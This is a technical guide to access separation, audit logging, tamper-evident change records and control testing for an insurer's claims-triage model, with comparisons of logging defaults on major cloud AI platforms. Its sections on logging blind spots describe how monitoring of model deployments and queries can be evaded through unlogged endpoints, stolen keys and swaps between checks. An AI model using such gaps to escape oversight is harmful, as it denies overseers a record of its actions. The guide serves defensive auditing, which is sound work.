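| Time | Each stage, with the time zone | UK time: requested 14 Sept 09:00; approved 15 Sept 10:20; 5% of claims 15 Sept 11:00; half 16 Sept 11:00; all 17 Sept 11:00 |
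| Affected endpoint | The endpoint whose answers change | claims-triage |

People type only the reason and the approver's note. Programs fill in the other fields from the identity tokens, the registry and the evaluation report, because a person copying a digest by hand can enter the wrong one, by accident or on purpose. The copying program does not release a version until the request, evaluation and approval fields are complete.

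The acting identity and the delegation field are easy to confuse. AWS attributes the endpoint change to triage-release, the pipeline's account, but either release engineer could have started the pipeline. When a feature called trusted identity propagation is switched on, AWS's log also records the user in a field called onBehalfOf (*Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail*, 2026). If an AI agent had started the release, the delegation field would need to include both the agent and the person who asked it to.

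The insurer can easily check for unrecorded changes by comparing the old digest in each record with the new digest in the previous record for the same endpoint. If they differ, somebody changed the model in between without recording it. The check misses a change that somebody reversed before the next record.

The insurer uses the same form for the 188 yearly changes to prompts, filters and thresholds. It keeps these settings in one file, enters the file's digest in the two digest fields, and leaves the training data field blank.

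### Tracing a disputed answer

Four months later, a claimant complains that her payment came late. She had sent a scanned letter about an injured wrist, and nobody at the insurer looked at it for two days. An investigator traces the answer like this:

1. The claims system gives the number of the request to the model and the time of the answer, 1:47 a.m. on Saturday 19 September.
2. The query log has an entry for that request number. It contains the application's account, the digest of the weights (e27d…), the digest of the settings file and the answer, which was not to refer the claim.
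3. The digest e27d… leads to change 171, and so to the data scientist who requested it, the claims manager who approved it and the release engineer who deployed it.
4. The record also names test set 12. The investigator opens it and finds no scanned letters.
5. The record of the rollback shows that the old version referred this claim when a claims manager had it rerun on Monday.

All three people did their jobs properly. The fault was in the test claims, so the person who maintains them is also responsible, although the record for change 171 doesn't name that person. Without the test set's version number, the investigator would probably have blamed the approver.

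The second step depends on the endpoint recording which version answered each query. The time of the query would have been enough to identify the version on Saturday, when one version handled every claim, but not on Wednesday afternoon, when two versions each handled half.

### What the platforms log by default

No platform keeps the insurer's change record for it, but the platform's log is a useful second account of events because the company that produces it has no stake in the insurer's internal disputes. The log's contents depend heavily on the platform and on which settings are switched on.

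| | Training and fine-tuning jobs | Deployments | Prompt edits | Individual queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker | On by default | On by default | No event named | Off by default |
| Amazon Bedrock | On by default | On by default | Probably on, for agents kept in Bedrock | On at one address, off at the other |
| Azure OpenAI | Probably off by default | On by default | No event named | Off by default |
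| Google Agent Platform | Always on | Always on | No event named | Off by default |
| OpenAI platform | No event named | No event named | No event named | Not in the audit log |

**AWS.** CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records SageMaker's control-plane requests, including those to create training jobs and endpoints. AWS keeps these records for 90 days unless the customer sets up longer storage, so the record of the 17 September deployment would disappear in mid-December, before the claimant complained.

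Queries to a SageMaker endpoint are "data events", which cost extra to log and which CloudTrail records only if somebody enables them. Even then, the log omits the contents of the request. An older AWS page, *Logging and monitoring*, says that CloudTrail doesn't log these queries at all, which is out of date. Some training is now a data event too. In a SageMaker training session, a program sends training operations one at a time, and AWS classes each operation as a data event and hides its details. An organisation that relies on the default log could miss most of what happened in such a session.

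AWS's sample entries also show why the insurer needs its own digests. The entry for creating an endpoint lists a configuration name, and the entry for creating a model lists a software container labelled "latest", but neither includes a digest. The container's publisher can move that label to a new container, so the same entry could describe two different models.

Bedrock is AWS's service for using other companies' models, and customers can reach it at two addresses. At bedrock-runtime, CloudTrail logs every query by default. At bedrock-mantle, the newer-style address that accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, queries are data events, which CloudTrail doesn't log until someone enables that logging, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. A developer who moves an application from bedrock-runtime to bedrock-mantle may therefore stop logging its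 queries without knowing it. Log searches that filter on the old address's name will also miss events from the new one. CloudTrail does log the creation of fine-tuning jobs at bedrock-mantle by default, including the name of the training file.

AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* adds that CloudTrail logs every operation on Bedrock's agents. That should include edits to an agent's instructions, though an administrator should check whether the log entry contains the new text. Recording the text of queries requires a separate feature, invocation logging. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, this feature is off by default and covers only calls made through the bedrock-runtime endpoint. It records the caller's identity automatically, but the caller supplies any labels, such as a team name, so a thief could label their queries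 with another team's name.

Azure's activity log automatically records operations on a resource itself, such as creating it. All operations within the resource, including queries, go to resource logs, which nobody can search until an administrator creates a "diagnostic setting" specifying where to store them, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*. Microsoft classes fine-tuning and file uploads as data-plane operations, which suggests that they, like queries, appear only in resource logs.

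Graeber, who works for the security company Red Canary, found in *Artificial authentication* that the resource log category "Request and Response Logs" records the length of each request and response but not the text. Its entries identify the caller only if it logged in through Entra ID. If the caller used an API key, the identity field is empty and the last part of the network address is hidden. Graeber also lists a "Deployments_Create" operation that accepted an API key alone through an old version of Azure's interface, and reports that attackers have abused that version. If Azure still accepts it, a stolen key can deploy a model as well as query one, and the automatic activity log may not show the deployment.

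To record the text, the customer has to put Azure's API Management gateway in front of the model, as Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration* also notes. The gateway logs at most 8,192 bytes of each request, so it would cut off a long claim letter.

Google always logs when someone starts a tuning job, deploys a model to an endpoint or moves a version alias, and customers can't turn this off. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists queries under Data Access logs, which someone has to enable. It lists no operation for editing a saved prompt. Google's permissions for datasets also cover saved prompts, so an edit might appear as a change to a dataset, but the only way to be sure is to edit a test prompt and check the logs.

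No single Google log records both who sent a query and what it said. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, the Data Access log records the caller's identity and address, while request-response logging records full prompts and answers. Request-response logging keeps only a sample of queries, so if it kept one in a hundred, it would have a 99 per cent chance of missing any particular query. Applications that share a standard API key all appear under one service account, and queries in "express mode" leave no audit log that the customer can read.

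An owner has to switch on OpenAI's audit log. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* defines 51 types of event, mostly about users, keys, roles and projects. None is for starting a fine-tuning job, editing a stored prompt, sending a query or changing a federation mapping. The log helps to establish who held a right on a given day, but not whether they used it. The closest event to a deployment is giving another project permission to use a fine-tuned model. OpenAI has a separate setting for logging the content of API calls.

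OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes the audit log as immutable. Once a customer turns logging on, they have to ask OpenAI's support staff to turn it off. But OpenAI doesn't promise to keep the entries for any fixed time, so the insurer should export them.

### Making tampering visible

A dishonest data scientist might falsify the record for change 171 to show that the model referred all 100 injury claims. Three measures make this harder, and each makes up for a weakness in another.

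The insurer can link the entries with hashes. Whenever something happens to a change, the release program adds an entry to the end of the log and never edits an earlier one. It joins the new entry, rₙ, to the previous entry's hash, hₙ₋₁, and hashes the two together:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Every hash then depends on all the entries before it, so an edit to one entry alters every hash from there on. With invented and shortened hashes:

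| Entry | Hash when written | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of change 171: 98 of 100 referred (edited to 100) | b7c2 | 08de |
| Approval of change 171 | 51e9 | c4a0 |
| Release to 5 per cent of claims | d06f | 7b13 |

If the data scientist edits only the first entry, its hash no longer matches, and a short script will detect the mismatch. But if she can write to the whole log, she can recalculate all three hashes so that the chain passes the check again. She could also delete the last few entries and leave a shorter, valid chain. Someone outside the system can detect both changes by keeping a copy of the latest hash. The insurer could email it to a claims manager every evening, and anyone who later compared d06f with 7b13 would know that somebody had rewritten the log.

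The chain reveals an edit but can't undo it, so the insurer also needs write-once storage, which keeps a file from being changed or deleted before a set date. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) recommends immutable backups, especially for log data. Some products let a privileged account lift the restriction early, which defeats the purpose if the platform administrator has that account. Mistakes are also permanent, so the insurer has to correct them with a new entry.

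On Azure, a user needs the Monitoring Contributor role, or an equivalent, to change the diagnostic settings that control what gets logged. Even if the insurer gave that role to someone in internal audit, the platform administrator could assign it to herself as well. The logs should therefore go to a separate cloud account that she doesn't administer. The log administrator should have no right to query, retrain or deploy the model.

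None of these measures reveals an event that was never logged. Suppose someone on the insurer's staff used a leftover key to query the model while query logging was off. Even with an intact chain, untouched storage and an honest log administrator, there would be no trace of the query. A log of requests also would not show that somebody had swapped the model in a self-hosted server's folder.

Finding such gaps requires comparing the log with a source outside it. The applications can count the queries they send, and the insurer can compare that count with the number logged. A filter that writes an entry for every query it examines should have about 200,000 entries a day, and a filter that isn't running will have none. For Azure, Graeber recommends logging a response header that shows whether the content filter ran on each request. Counting the requests that were filtered could have exposed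 the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters on the first day.

### Storage, retention and privacy

A log entry of about 1 KB can hold a query's time, account, digests and answer, but not a claim letter. At 200,000 queries a day, these entries take up 200 MB a day, or 73 GB a year. The year's 240 change records, at 10 KB each, take up 2.4 MB, about 1/30,000 as much. Ten years of change records would take up 24 MB.

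Change records should last longer than query entries. An old query entry is useless if its digest leads to a deleted record, so the insurer should keep each change record at least until the last query entry for that model version has expired.

Storing the letters costs more, though still not much. If they average 4 KB of text, a year's worth takes up another 292 GB. Privacy is a better reason than cost not to store them. Claim letters contain addresses, details of injuries and sometimes medical histories, and logging them creates a second copy that engineers can read. A thief who stole the logs could get 73 million letters if the insurer kept them for a year, compared with 6 million if it deleted them after 30 days.

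Anyone who can read the logs could use them to copy the triage model, even without permission to query it. Google Cloud has a separate role for reading Data Access logs, but it warns that if customers store these logs in their own log bucket, anyone who can read the bucket can read the logs.

In guidance written mainly for high-threat, high-value systems, the NSA and its partners advise collecting inputs and outputs. This is useful because a log without the text would not have shown the near-identical prompts that revealed the copying of Claude. For ordinary disputes, the query log needs only the claim number and a hash of the text, because the insurer already has the letter in its claims system. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that the stored letter is the one the model received, provided the claims system keeps exactly the text that the application sent. The hash should be keyed,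 so that nobody can calculate it without a secret. Otherwise, someone could confirm a guess at a short message by hashing it.

| What the insurer keeps | Period | Size at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Change records | 10 years | 24 MB |
| Query entries without the letters | 2 years | 146 GB |
| Letters, as sent to the model | 30 days | 24 GB |

These periods are reasonable starting points, but the law may require longer ones. The letters should stay out of the write-once storage, because the insurer couldn't delete one early if a customer had a right to have it erased. Developers also have to keep personal data out of labels. AWS copies any metadata that a bedrock-mantle caller attaches to a query into CloudTrail, so a customer's name used as a label would end up in a log that was supposed to contain no personal data.

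### Alerts

Microsoft advises that every alert should have a specific response, and that anything that can wait belongs in a report. By that standard, the insurer shouldn't raise an alert for every change to its endpoint. Its 72 large changes take three steps each and its 168 smaller ones take two, so an alert for each step would make 552 a year, nearly all for approved work. The people receiving them would soon stop reading them. It is better to raise an alert only when something doesn't match.

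| Alert | How to detect it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone disables or narrows logging | AWS: a deleted invocation-logging configuration or a change to the selected data events. OpenAI: an "organization.updated" event that changes API call logging. Azure: a changed diagnostic setting | Restore logging, then ask why |
| The served digest matches no approval | A program compares the two every five minutes | Restore the last released version |
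| The endpoint changes without a change record | Compare the platform's log with the change records | Call the person named in the log |
| The log has fewer queries than the applications sent | Compare the counts every hour | Check log delivery and look for a bypass |
| Someone lists API keys | Azure's activity log, "listkeys" operations | Replace the keys unless the request was expected |
| A query arrives with no identity | Azure's resource logs, empty identity field | Find the key and retire it |

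The alert for an unapproved digest is the most valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone logging the change. It would catch a doctored file in a self-hosted server's folder as readily as a bad deployment in the cloud. With a check every five minutes, an unapproved model would give about 700 answers before the alert. The check would miss a model that was swapped in and removed between two checks, but on a cloud platform the endpoint changes would still trigger the third alert.

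If possible, the server should calculate the digest as it loads the file and report that. Hashing the file in the released folder shows what the server will load next, which may not be what it is running now. The settings file needs the same check, or the alert will miss more than three-quarters of the insurer's changes.

For organisations that still use keys on Azure, Graeber also suggests comparing queries with the log of Azure's key vault. If an application fetches its key from the vault for each query, every query should have a matching log entry within about two minutes. A query without one probably came from somebody using a copy of the key. Applications that fetch the key once and keep it in memory would set off false alerts all day, so the check works only if developers build the application to fetch the key each time.

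The alerts should go to the log administrator and a claims manager as well as the platform administrator, because the platform administrator may be the person who turned the logging off.

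## Testing the separation and auditing it

The insurer's role table and policies describe who should be able to do what, but somebody has to try to break the separation to find out whether it works. When NIST released a draft of its guide for assessors, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it said that assessments should establish whether controls work as intended, and warned that they are not about checklists or "generating paperwork to pass inspections".

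The assessor should be someone who neither grants access to the model nor uses it, such as an internal auditor at the insurer. The NSA and its partners recommend hiring outside experts to audit and attack an AI system before it goes into service, because they may find weaknesses the organisation's own staff have missed.

### What counts as evidence

NIST's guide *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* lists three assessment methods: examine, interview and test. People being audited tend to offer documents to examine, because documents are easy to produce.

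| Question | What looks like evidence | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a data scientist deploy a model? | A written policy; the role table | The platform refuses her attempt, and the log records it |
| Have former employees lost access? | A review signed by their manager | The platform's own account list matches today's staff list, and old credentials fail |
| Did somebody approve the running model? | A screenshot of the registry | The digest of the loaded file matches an approval dated before the release |
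| Did the approver review the change? | Her name in the approval field | Her recorded judgements on the changed claims; the planted faults she caught |
| Is the log complete? | A settings page with logging switched on | The assessor finds her own test actions in it |

A screenshot records what the system displayed to one account at one moment. It might come from the test system, or from before somebody changed the setting. The assessor can ask the engineer to open the page again while she watches or, better, check the setting herself with a read-only account.

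Policies are still useful because the auditor can learn from them what the platform should refuse. An outside certificate may also be worth something, but she should read its scope first, since it may cover the payroll system and leave out the model platform. Interviews are good for finding workarounds that no settings page would show, such as everyone using one colleague's login on Fridays.

### Attempting what each role forbids

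The platform administrator creates a test account for each of the insurer's six roles, including her own and the log administrator's. The assessor then tries the same six actions with each account.

| Test account | Query | Start training | Approve a version | Change the endpoint | Change logging | Assign a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Works | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
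| Trainer | Refused | Works | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Approver | Refused | Refused | Works | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Deployer | Refused | Refused | Refused | Works | Refused | Refused |
| Log administrator | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Works | Refused |
| Platform administrator | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused | Works |

Six of the 36 attempts should succeed, and the other 30 should fail. Without the six successes, the failures would be weak evidence of separation, because an account with an expired password also fails every attempt.

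The error message should also give a lack of permission as the reason for the failure. A "not found" error may mean only that the assessor mistyped the endpoint's name, and a timeout may mean that the network was down.

She can test the live endpoint fairly safely by using an application's account to request a switch to the version already in service. If the platform accepts the request, the separation has failed, though claimants notice nothing. If it returns an error about the version instead of the permission, the account has probably passed the permission check, and she should treat the separation as failed until someone shows otherwise. Testing on a copy of the endpoint is less risky, but the copy's permissions may differ from the real ones.

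Test accounts miss permissions that a person holds outside their role, because each account has only what its role grants. Only the fourth data scientist had the leftover permission to pass triage-release, so AWS would have refused the same request from a test account in the trainer role, and the assessor would have recorded the test as passed. The assessor therefore also needs to test each real person's permissions, either by copying them to a test account or by watching the person try the request. This takes about a day for ten people.

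The 36 attempts also cover only direct requests. The calculation of effective permissions supplies a list of indirect ones, and the assessor should try those that would do the most damage:

- As a trainer, start a job under triage-release.
- From inside a training job, write a file to the released folder.
- As a deployer, point the endpoint at a candidate that nobody has approved.
- As a deployer, edit the program that copies approved files.
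- As a claims analyst, ask an AI agent to start a retraining job.

All five should fail.

The platform administrator's row in the table is nearly worthless as evidence, because she can give herself any permission she lacks. The assessor should have her try this without warning the people who receive the alerts. If the insurer has made her role temporary, she should need a claims manager's approval before she can start. Either way, an alert should reach the log administrator within minutes. If nobody has phoned the platform administrator by the end of the day, the alert doesn't work, even if its settings look correct.

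The assessor also uses the access tests to test the logging, by noting the time of every attempt and checking that the log shows each one under the right name, including those that were refused.

A script can repeat the direct attempts every week, which is worthwhile because the results can change even when nobody at the insurer has changed anything. In 2023, for example, Microsoft added deployment permission to an existing role.

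### Comparing access lists with current staff

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* tells organisations to review users' privileges at intervals they choose and remove those no longer needed. The review should start from two lists made by different people: the personnel department's list of staff and their jobs, and the model platform's own list of accounts, roles and keys. The identity provider's list is not enough because it omits roles assigned directly on the platform.

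At the insurer, ten people should have access: four data scientists, two claims managers, two release engineers and two administrators. So should nine service accounts, which belong to the three applications and to the programs that train, evaluate, register, copy, serve and release models. Suppose the platform lists 23 identities instead of 19. The extra four might be:

- a data scientist who moved to the pricing team in May
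- a contractor whose contract has ended
- an account called "test-admin" that nobody remembers creating
- a service account for an application that the insurer retired last year

A script that looked only for accounts of people who had left the company would miss three of these. The data scientist still works there, and the other two accounts never belonged to anyone in the personnel records. Contractors are often missing from those records too, so the assessor may need a separate list from whoever hires them. Each service account needs a named owner who can explain what it is for.

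If the insurer compares the lists once a quarter, a leftover account goes unnoticed for about 45 days on average. A nightly script would find it by the next morning if the personnel list was up to date.

Many organisations send each manager a list of their staff's permissions and ask them to confirm it. A manager may not know that a role called "user" includes the right to deploy. The assessor should ask how many permissions past reviews removed. If eight quarterly reviews in a row removed none, the managers have probably been approving the lists without checking them.

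### Matching served digests with approvals

The assessor next checks that the insurer approved what the endpoint has been serving. To check what is running now, she gets the digests of the loaded weights and the settings file and looks for an approval of each. Each approval must come before the release. If a claims manager approved a version on Wednesday that had been live since Tuesday, that version ran for a day without approval, even though the record now looks complete.

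She can check the past year in the same way, because the insurer's query log stores the weight digest and the settings digest with each of the year's 73 million queries. A short program can list the distinct digests. The insurer began the year with one set of weights and one settings file, then retrained the model 52 times and changed the settings 188 times. The log should therefore contain at most 53 weight digests and 189 settings digests, all of them in the change records. Any other digest means that the endpoint processed claims with weights or settings that nobody recorded.

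This catches a model that somebody swapped in and out between two of the five-minute checks. The endpoint answers more than two queries a second, so even a ten-second swap would leave about 23 entries.

A doctored file would pass if the server copied its digest from the registry instead of calculating it from the loaded file. To test this, the assessor can change one harmless byte in a model file on a test server, reload the model, and see whether the reported digest changes.

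### How many changes to check

Auditors often check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If *K* of *N* changes lacked approval, the chance that a random sample of *n* changes includes at least one of them is

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For the insurer's 240 changes:

| Changes without approval | Sample of 25 | Sample of 60 | Sample of 120 | All 240 |
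|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 74% | 97% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 58% | 88% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

A sample of 60 of the 240 changes will probably expose a sloppy team that skipped approval a dozen times. It is much less likely to detect fraud, because a dishonest employee needs only one unapproved change, and the sample would miss it three times out of four. A clean result is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because if ten changes lacked approval, the sample would still miss all of them about one time in 20.

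Sampling made sense when a person had to pull each record from a filing cabinet. The insurer's records are structured data, so a script can check all 240 in seconds. For each change, it should confirm that:

- the record names an approver who held that role on the day
- the approver is neither the requester nor the release engineer
- the approval came before the release
- the approved digest is the one the endpoint served

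This finds every recorded case, but the 240 don't include unrecorded changes. Finding those requires the comparison with the query log or with the platform's own log of endpoint changes. An auditor who takes a sample should draw it from the platform's log, because a sample of the change records would miss any change that somebody kept out of them.

A script also can't check whether an approver read anything, so the assessor should study some changes closely. At half an hour each, 25 changes take about a day and a half. She should include every emergency change and every removal of a filter, and choose the rest at random. The people under audit should not choose the sample. She should also save a copy of the log's latest hash before she names the changes she wants, so that she can detect any later edits to those records.

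For each one, she reads the request, the evaluation and the approver's notes, and asks the approver to explain the decision. A manager who approved a change 40 seconds after opening the report did not review it. She can also rerun the evaluation for one or two retrainings. The record for change 171 identifies the model file and the test claims, so the model should again refer about 98 of the 100 injury claims. If it refers only 60, somebody falsified the report or changed the test.

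### What the law requires

Most of the EU AI Act's relevant duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The company that provides it and the company that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, says otherwise. The provider must also keep the technical documentation for ten years. The Act also requires cybersecurity appropriate to the risk, including protection against outsiders who try to alter the system's behaviour and, where appropriate, against poisoned training data. The Act doesn't require different people to train and deploy a model.

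The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed the duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

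The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not sorting claims. The insurer's triage model is therefore probably not high-risk, though a lawyer should confirm this. If the model were high-risk, the insurer would have the duties of both provider and user, because it built the model for itself. Its two years of query entries would exceed the six-month minimum.

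### Standards and official guidance

ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. It requires developers and operators to control access to interfaces, models, data and training pipelines, and operators to log what the system and its users do. Although the requirements use the word "shall", they bind an organisation only if it has promised to meet them or if a law, regulator or contract obliges it to.

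NIST's catalogue is mandatory for US federal agencies and optional for most other organisations. Under AC-5, its control on separation of duties, each organisation lists the duties that need separating, then sets permissions to match. A company could list only invoicing and payment, leave out its models, and truthfully report that it has implemented AC-5. An assessor should therefore read the list before accepting the claim.

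NIST gives the example that people who administer access should not also administer audit functions, so the insurer's platform administrator and log administrator must be different people. In AC-6, its text on least privilege, NIST also warns that software running with more privileges than the person who started it may indirectly give her more than she was assigned, as happened with triage-release.

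CM-3, the NIST control on managing changes, has the organisation decide which kinds of change need approval, document each decision and keep the records for a period it chooses. An insurer that left out changes to prompts and thresholds would exempt 188 of its 240 changes from approval. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, another NIST control, includes a stricter option that requires two qualified people to approve and carry out each change to the components an organisation selects. Both must be able to judge whether the change matches what was approved. NIST suggests rotating the two roles among staff to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people where public safety depends on an immediate response.

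An older copy of the catalogue is sufficient for these four controls, because the list of changes in NIST's minor update of August 2025 includes none of them.

Separation of duties also appears in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a shorter set of outcomes that many companies use voluntarily. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*, one outcome is that access permissions follow least privilege and separation of duties. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, organises its advice on AI by the framework's outcomes.

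The joint guidance that NSA led in 2024 is advisory, and CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* only "encourages" organisations to apply it. The guidance gives two-person control of model weights as an example of how to close a gap in a system's defences. A company that followed this example exactly might still let one person edit its prompts alone. The guidance's closing list of particularly important measures includes limiting access to the weights but does not mention a second person. The guidance also excludes organisations that merely use AI systems deployed by others, so it would not cover the insurer's use of Claude to summarise letters.

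NIST's draft outline of January 2026 has even less force. It is a discussion draft of one "overlay", NIST's term for a set of controls adapted to AI, and NIST states that organisations are not required to use even the finished overlays. The outline advises separate identities for training pipelines and inference services. Its list of controls, which NIST acknowledges is incomplete, omits AC-5. However, the outline assumes that organisations already use certain standard controls, and STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* includes AC-5 among them.

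The outline also lists CM-3, CM-5 and the review of audit records among the controls it may add. It suggests that organisations set quality measures for their models and not deploy a model that fails them. One of its two use cases is a model that screens job applicants' résumés and learns from later hiring decisions. This resembles the insurer's case in that strangers write much of the text the model processes.

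NIST planned to publish a full draft for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), but the project's page still listed none in October, after NIST had renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. An executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Documents published before the change keep their old titles, so anyone looking for a newer draft should search for both the old acronym, COSAiS, and the new one, COSIS.

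MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may extend its log-management guidance to cover events in a model's life cycle and the origins of models and data. For now, an organisation that adopts AC-5 has to add retraining, approval and deployment to its own list of separated duties.
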